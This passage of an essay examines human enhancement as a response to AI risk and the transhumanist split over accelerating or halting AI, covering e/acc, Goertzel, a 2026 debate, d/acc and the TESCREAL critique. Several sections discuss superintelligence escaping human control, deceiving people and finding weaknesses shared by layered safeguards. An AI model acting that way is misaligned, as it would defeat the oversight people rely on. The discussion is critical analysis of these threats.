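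Parents who select embryos will also have their own aims. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, who thinks people would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT, where AI companies also recruit.

A strict halt would answer much of this objection, because enhanced researchers could study control but could not legally build a superintelligence. That is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to propose the halt and human enhancement together. But inspectors would have to enforce the ban against people much cleverer than themselves, some of whom might be confident that they could build a superintelligence safely. Enhanced people could also be dangerous themselves, like the upload whose takeover Bostrom feared in 2002.

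### Joining brains to computers

Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. When he presented its plans in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them come along. He thought the problem was largely speed, because people take in a great deal through their eyes but can answer a computer only as fast as their fingers move. Vance's *The Merge* describes a common hope in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will eventually merge.

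Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and a computer translates it into cursor movements. Some of the threads later pulled back from his brain, and the company changed its methods for the patients after him.

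Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiasts' account that relies on the company's own reports, counts 21 participants in late January 2026. Several of them could send 8 to 10 bits a second, the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and one exceeded 10. Some could type up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving different fingers. Neuralink says the device has caused no serious harm, but no regulator has approved it for general use. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, describes enhancement implants for healthy people as a later plan.

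These results matter a great deal to people who cannot move their hands, but they do not offer protection against AI. Healthy people can already send as much information with a mouse, and that does not give them control over a superintelligence.

A much faster implant would not solve the problem, because typing seldom takes most of the time. Suppose a manager needs ten minutes to judge whether an AI system's plan is safe and one minute to type a reply. An implant a hundred times as fast as her keyboard would cut the total from eleven minutes to just over ten. If the system produced a new plan every second, she could judge about one in 600 and would have to approve or reject the others unread. Bostrom made the related objection in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so the slow part is making sense of the information.

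Control also requires knowing what to ask for and being able to tell whether you got it. A chess beginner with a direct link to a champion program could play its moves instantly, but could not tell a brilliant sacrifice from a mistake. He could overrule the program, but he would usually lose when he did, so he would probably stop overruling it eventually. A link that carries signals into the brain would also give a badly designed machine a new way to influence the person who is supposed to control it.

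Musk's supporters could answer, much as Kurzweil did, that a complete merger would leave no separate machine to control. But the artificial part of the merged mind would do most of the thinking, and its goals would depend on how engineers had built and trained it. Unless the engineers had already solved the control problem, those goals could conflict with the person's within the merged mind.

Implants have an advantage in timing because adults can use them without waiting for a new generation. Yet the company took two years to reach 21 participants, all of whom use the device to regain a lost ability. If implants ever make healthy people think faster, AI developers will be able to buy them too.

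### The charge of eugenics

Unlike an implant, which adults can choose for themselves, embryo selection determines who is born, and choosing embryos for intelligence invites comparison with eugenics. Karavani and colleagues recall that Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century, wanted to breed people for higher intelligence. Some countries soon acted on his idea by forcibly sterilising people whose mental traits officials considered undesirable.

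Critics object to more than the historical resemblance. A clinic that ranks embryos by predicted intelligence treats some possible children as better than others, which may encourage contempt for living people who would have ranked low. Parents who dislike the practice may feel they have to join in so that their own children can compete. The treatment is expensive, so the rich would benefit first and could pass the advantage on.

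The scores also work better for some groups than for others. In the 2026 study, their effect among African Americans was 66 per cent as large as among people of European ancestry. According to UC Davis, the historian Emily Merchant found that scores for educational attainment explain about 15 per cent of the differences in attainment among unrelated white Americans, about 5 per cent among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

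Truthdig makes the charge against Yudkowsky personally. It quotes him wondering whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman ones were possible, and comparing that choice to deliberately having a "very crippled child". In another conversation he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, though he added that people do not face this choice. Truthdig calls this outlook "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than earlier eugenics because it would replace the human species instead of trying to improve it. The remarks suggest that Yudkowsky would regard some parents who refused to enhance their children as wronging them. However, they are about a distant posthuman future, and a person could reject them and still favour embryo selection.

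Defenders reply that the great evil of the old eugenics was coercion. Governments decided who was fit to have children and sterilised people against their will. With embryo selection, the parents decide, nobody loses the right to have a family, and couples can refuse the test. Different parents will value different things, so no official has to define the ideal child. Parents already try to give their children advantages through schooling and diet, and many use genetic tests to avoid serious disease. The selected child has no obvious complaint, because if the parents had chosen differently, somebody else would have been born. Defenders can also argue that inequality is a reason to subsidise the treatment for poorer families, as governments do with education, rather than to forbid it to everyone.

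This reply rebuts the comparison with forced sterilisation, at least for people who do not regard an early embryo as a person. It is a weaker answer to concerns about social pressure, because parents may find it hard to refuse something even when the law lets them. Some defenders would add to that pressure. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents are ethically obliged to select the best children, as Karavani and colleagues note. A subsidy would not help families much if the scores hardly worked for people of their ancestry. In many countries, parents do not have the choice at all. Much of Europe permits genetic testing of embryos only where the risk of a serious disease is high, and China forbids selection for traits, whereas the United States does not regulate the practice.

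The defence that enhancement would be voluntary also fits parents who act for their own reasons better than it fits a plan to protect humanity from AI. Such a plan needs enough exceptionally clever people by a certain date, and needs them to work on a particular problem. If too few parents volunteered, the organisers would have to give up or pressure more parents to take part. The children would have had no say in the purpose for which others had selected them, and they might prefer to do other work.

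## Transhumanists divided over the pace of AI since 2022

Human enhancement can protect people from AI only if AI development is delayed until enhancement is available, and transhumanists disagree about whether to delay it. They had argued about this on the Extropians' mailing list, but the disagreement had few practical consequences until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, Yudkowsky has campaigned for a worldwide ban, while some people who share his hopes for long life and posthuman minds want AI development to speed up.

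### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible, and oppose efforts to slow it. The best-known group calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

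Their argument starts from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture energy from its surroundings, and life began in this way.
2. Larger and cleverer civilisations are better at finding energy and putting it to use.
3. The universe is therefore biased towards futures that contain such civilisations.
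4. People should go along with this bias, which the founders call the "will of the universe".

The last step does not follow, because even if physics favours a certain future, people need some other reason to want it. The young Yudkowsky made a similar mistake when he expected any clever machine to discover a morality built into the universe. Energy is also a poor measure of success. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. A machine that killed everyone and then surrounded the Sun with solar panels would do extremely well by that measure. The founders say that civilisations should turn energy into "utility", but thermodynamics does not determine whose utility counts.

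Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made a more ordinary case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that free markets lift people out of poverty and are the best way to support technology, and that markets and innovation together spiral "continuously upward". He also wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die by blocking AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". 404 Media objected that he was attacking a straw man, since most critics of particular technologies are happy with technology in general.

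Andreessen is right that delaying AI can cause deaths, but he leaves out the deaths it could prevent. Suppose a million people would die because a year's delay kept them from getting treatments that AI would have found. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 8,200. To reject every delay, he would have to show that the danger is smaller than this or that a delay would not reduce it, and the deaths from slower medicine are not evidence for either.

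Only some accelerationists are transhumanists. Jezos described his earlier outlook as having a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and in a passage quoted by the newsletter Memia, e/acc's founders wrote that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They nevertheless contrasted e/acc with transhumanism, saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This contrast is odd, since transhumanists have wanted to upload their minds for decades. A better contrast is over who should benefit: most transhumanists want living people to become posthuman, whereas e/acc's founders want intelligence to spread, whoever or whatever possesses it. Even so, a veteran of the Extropians' list accepts the e/acc label in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

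Andreessen's hopes are more conventional, and many people share them without wanting to upload their minds. In a podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), he and his business partner discussed how technology can improve the quality of life and help marginalised communities.

### Max More and the multiplied odds

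Max More shares the accelerationists' dislike of regulators, but he does not want AI as fast as possible. In 2023 he published an essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", and the British futurist David Wood replied to it. Wood (2023) writes in *The rise of AI* that More borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The machine must have real intelligence, pursue its own aims, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight must hold, the chance of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities.

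If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the product is 0.4 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 43 per cent, so modest disagreements about the conditions become much larger ones about the conclusion. The conditions also affect one another. A machine that improves itself and deceives people is much more likely to be uncontrollable, so estimating each probability separately gives a product that is too low. The machine may not have to be unique either, because several machines whose goals took no account of people could be as dangerous as one.

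Wood objected that there are many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone might hack or misconfigure a system, its design might have a flaw, or it might interact with other systems in ways nobody foresaw. Each of these possibilities adds to the risk. If four independent dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one will.

More conceded much of this. He replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities, and had ended up listing his own obstacles to disaster without attaching any. He agreed that adding probabilities makes sense for the full range of dangers, but said he had been answering people who proclaimed one specific scenario of doom. That is a fair defence of his essay, though it leaves him with less reason to be calm about AI as a whole.

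More also denied that he wanted the benefits of AI without any safety measures. He pointed out that his proposals would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wanted courts to hold the makers and users of AI liable for damage, supported by product recalls, contract law and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, arguing that regulators respond to their own incentives and that companies often capture the agencies that regulate them. He cited the American nuclear regulator as an example. Wood thought regulators could distinguish between local failures that people learn from and failures that would ruin everyone.

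More's remedy is weakest against extinction. Courts award damages after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue. An insurer can charge a careless laboratory higher premiums, but it has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim. His Proactionary Principle had the same problem with disasters that nobody survives.

### Ben Goertzel's case for going faster

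Ben Goertzel accepts much more of Yudkowsky's view than More does. In an interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he expected human-level AI by about 2029 and significantly superhuman AI within another six to twelve months. He also agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, though he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether it would.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky have argued about this for a quarter of a century. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down or perhaps stop, and also showed him Flare, the programming language meant for Yudkowsky's own AI. If Goertzel's memory is right, Yudkowsky was urging others to be careful two years before he decided to stop his own project. Goertzel later ran research at the Singularity Institute for a time and left on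 friendly terms without changing his mind.

Goertzel's main argument, published in October 2025, is that engineers will start from human values and culture when they build machine minds, and will give them the purpose of serving at least some people. Yudkowsky's institute used to argue that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel thinks this may be true but doesn't matter, because nobody chooses minds at random. He compares building these minds to raising children. A random child would not love him, but his own children are not random, because he brought them up.

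Goertzel also doubts that high intelligence often goes with narrow or cruel goals. He observes that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans care about a wider range of creatures than other mammals do. The pattern is real, but mammals that raise their young need both intelligence and affection, and machines have no such history linking the two. Humans' wider concern also hasn't stopped them from running factory farms. Goertzel has a mathematical argument that a well-designed machine that starts out compassionate would probably stay compassionate as it improves itself, but he told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind.

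Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when governments and companies try to use the technology against each other. He would rather see thousands of groups develop AI openly than leave it to a few politicians, and he fears that alarm about extinction will lead governments to hand control to a small elite. He also thinks that without AI, people may destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent", because he thought nobody had a rational way to estimate it.

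Shapira then asked Goertzel whether he would turn an imaginary dial that halved the time every researcher needed for the next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expected to reach general AI before the large companies and the Chinese government, and to stay ahead if everyone went twice as fast. But his lead would shrink. If his team needs four years and a rival needs six, the dial cuts these to two and three, and he has one year instead of two to teach his machine good values. His answer also assumes that he is ahead, which is hard to believe when the most capable systems come from companies with far more computing power.

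### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians' list met online to argue about these disagreements. According to the Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, Ray Kurzweil opened it. The project had announced *AI and Human Change* as an unscripted conversation among four longtime friends: Yudkowsky, More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and leading transhumanist who is married to More. The project released an edited video later that month.

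Two written accounts agree on the main points. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who belongs to what he calls the "hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is more detailed but unsigned, and may attribute some remarks to the wrong speaker.

| | How dangerous is superintelligence? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | It will kill everyone if people build it by methods they do not understand | Ban it worldwide, and enforce the ban by treaty |
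| More | Nobody has shown that catastrophe is likely, and ageing already kills everyone | Continue, with precautions in proportion to the evidence |
| Sandberg | The risk is real, and nobody can prove a complicated system safe | Build several layers of imperfect safeguards |
| Vita-More | The frightening stories assume rigid goals and leave out feedback and oversight | Let people and machines adapt to each other, and eventually merge |

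Yudkowsky's case rests on what he calls black boxes, systems whose inner workings even their builders cannot read. Engineers train today's AI systems rather than writing their rules, so they learn what a system does mainly by watching it. When More asked whether the danger was specific to this kind of system, Yudkowsky said that any black box would lead to much the same result. More suspected that large language models were reaching their limits and might never become superintelligent. If More is right, the danger is further away, but Yudkowsky's argument would also apply to whatever black box came next.

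More also asked why many AI systems, trained in different ways and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He suggested that a machine with several goals might settle for doing reasonably well on each and leave room for us. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people the same way as a machine with one goal. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but will not give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply about a single machine with many goals, but it is less complete when there are many machines, since some of them might care about people and be strong enough to protect them.

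Sandberg borrowed the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention, in which every safeguard has holes but the holes seldom line up. If each of three layers stops nine failures in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in 1,000 gets past them all. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually. The figures also understate the risk from a clever machine, which can look for a weakness that all the layers share. His model suits hackers and faulty software better than it suits Yudkowsky's superintelligence, and the two men seemed to have different dangers in mind.

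Vita-More observed that the four speakers, herself included, were good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned." Mindplex's writer concludes that people and machines will also have to live with some disagreement. But people put up with misalignment among themselves partly because they have to. The four speakers have roughly equal power, and none could get rid of the others.

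Yudkowsky summed up the dispute: "we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is largely right. More would have little reason to want superintelligence if he thought it would kill the people he hopes to save from ageing, and Yudkowsky would have no reason to ban it if he thought it would cure them. But when the odds are less extreme, the choice also depends on how much weight one gives future generations. More also values liberty highly. He argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat.

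The disagreement is partly about whether slowing down can work. Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China agree on a ban, North Korea breaks it, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they fear AI more than nuclear war. He would count this as a success if humanity survived. Sandberg thought that treaties have more force than people suppose, but that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He reasoned that nuclear weapons need huge enrichment plants, while the same AI program needs fewer and smaller computers each year. A ban might therefore be practical for some years and then become steadily more intrusive. Goertzel considers a halt nearly impossible already.

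Sandberg and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on enhancement. Sandberg proposed copying human brains into computers as a slower route to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky was fairly receptive. He suggested that a hundred extremely paranoid uploads could alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and proceed carefully. He trusts this more than AI because many people are friendly to begin with, and others could check whether they had stayed friendly.

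### Defensive acceleration

One idea raised in the debate was a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and automated lawyers to deal with troublesome AI. In 1997, Sandberg had wanted a similar defence against nanotechnology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned the idea into a general policy.

Buterin's essay "My Techno-Optimism" appeared in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might overtake people and become the dominant species. He proposed selective acceleration, which he called d/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wanted researchers to hurry with technologies that make it easier to protect people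 than to attack them, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He argued that people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful government to protect them.

The policy resembles Bostrom's differential technological development. But Bostrom was willing to let powerful states enforce it, and Buterin wants power spread widely. Buterin has since moved some way towards Bostrom. In January 2025 he added two measures in case defence was not enough. The milder was legal liability for those who build, deploy or use AI. The stronger was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt its own machines.

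This is a clever way to prevent favouritism, but somebody still has to make and inspect the chips, and the signatories could stop much of the world's AI at once. A decentralised movement would therefore be relying on central control. Buterin's willingness to consider this approach suggests that he doubts whether defences would always be ready in time.

Goertzel calls himself "more d/acc than e/acc". Shapira told him that he liked the d/acc future but could not imagine how it would work once many groups had superhuman machines. Goertzel answered that the machines would join in a loose network, partly a society and partly a single mind, because sharing ideas solves more problems than fighting does. Even if he is right, the machines could still treat outsiders badly, just as members of a cartel cooperate with each other but overcharge everyone else. Goertzel granted that the network could be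 malevolent if its members were. Nobody has yet settled whether defence is easier than attack with AI, the question Sandberg called the crux in 1997.

### Do optimists and alarmists share an ideology?

Some critics think these disputes hide a deeper agreement. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle", whose acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the belief that humanity should spread through space and transform the universe, and rationalism here means the movement around Yudkowsky's writings. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements form one family with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the race to build general AI grew out of that family. Their argument combines historical, moral and political claims, some of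 which may be right even if others are wrong.

The historical claim is largely right about people and institutions. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Goertzel and More all wrote to the same mailing list, and DeepMind found its first investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. Gleiberman also cites some revealing documents. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, years before effective altruists took up that question. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for anti-ageing research, calculated that it would add more healthy years of life than feeding the starving.

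The connection with eugenics is real but weaker. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Good hoped in 1962 for specially bred geniuses. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to overtake any such trend. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list that used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. These examples show that eugenic ideas were present in the movement, but not that the fear of AI came from them. Neither Wiener's warning about machines that pursue the wrong goal nor Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner example draws on eugenics.

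The moral claim is that people in these movements value posthumans above existing humans. In Truthdig, Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, but was worried that the organism wouldn't be better.

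Terminal extinction, however, covers very different cases. If everyone gradually chose to become software and nobody had biological children, our species would die out without anyone being killed. It would also die out, and leave successors, if machines killed everyone and then built a joyful civilisation of their own. A person can welcome the first case and be horrified by the second. The charge does apply to Yudkowsky, given his remark about sacrificing humanity to create godlike beings, and it could also be made against Jezos, who is indifferent to biology. It hardly fits More, who objects to caution mainly because people now alive are dying of old age.

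One political claim is that AI optimists and alarmists serve the same project even while they quarrel. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* compares the two camps to points about an inch apart on a map five feet square, with the researchers who study AI's present harms some three feet away. The comparison fits their views of the distant future, since many people in both camps hope for a civilisation of powerful minds among the stars. But their policies are incompatible, because Andreessen regards slowing AI as a form of murder and Yudkowsky would bomb data centres to stop it.

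Gleiberman offers a more subtle version, based on a close reading of the movement's strategy papers, fundraising appeals and philosophical articles. In her account, some transhumanists promised to save lives with new technology, and others promised to protect future generations from it. She calls the second method "inoculation", which means admitting a project's dangers early to protect it from later attack. Her documents show that worry about AI often accompanied a wish to build it. But they cannot show that the worry was a tactic, because someone who sincerely hoped for superintelligence and feared it would have written much the same things. Anyone who treats both praise and warnings as promotion also needs to specify what would count as evidence against that theory. A campaign for a worldwide ban seems a good candidate.

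Cremer and Kemp avoid part of this difficulty by criticising a set of beliefs instead of a list of movements. They call these beliefs, which concern posthuman value and the distant future, the techno-utopian approach, and they acknowledge that many publications reflect only some of them. A reader can check whether an author holds these beliefs without deciding which movement the author belongs to. Most people who now work on AI safety probably do not consider themselves transhumanists, and many would easily pass such a test.

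Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants governments to halt the work. Unlike Yudkowsky, Torres wants the halt to be permanent, because no one could guarantee that a machine that keeps rewriting itself will stay safe. Yudkowsky hopes that people will eventually learn how to build a safe one, so the two could support the same treaty until someone claimed to have done so.
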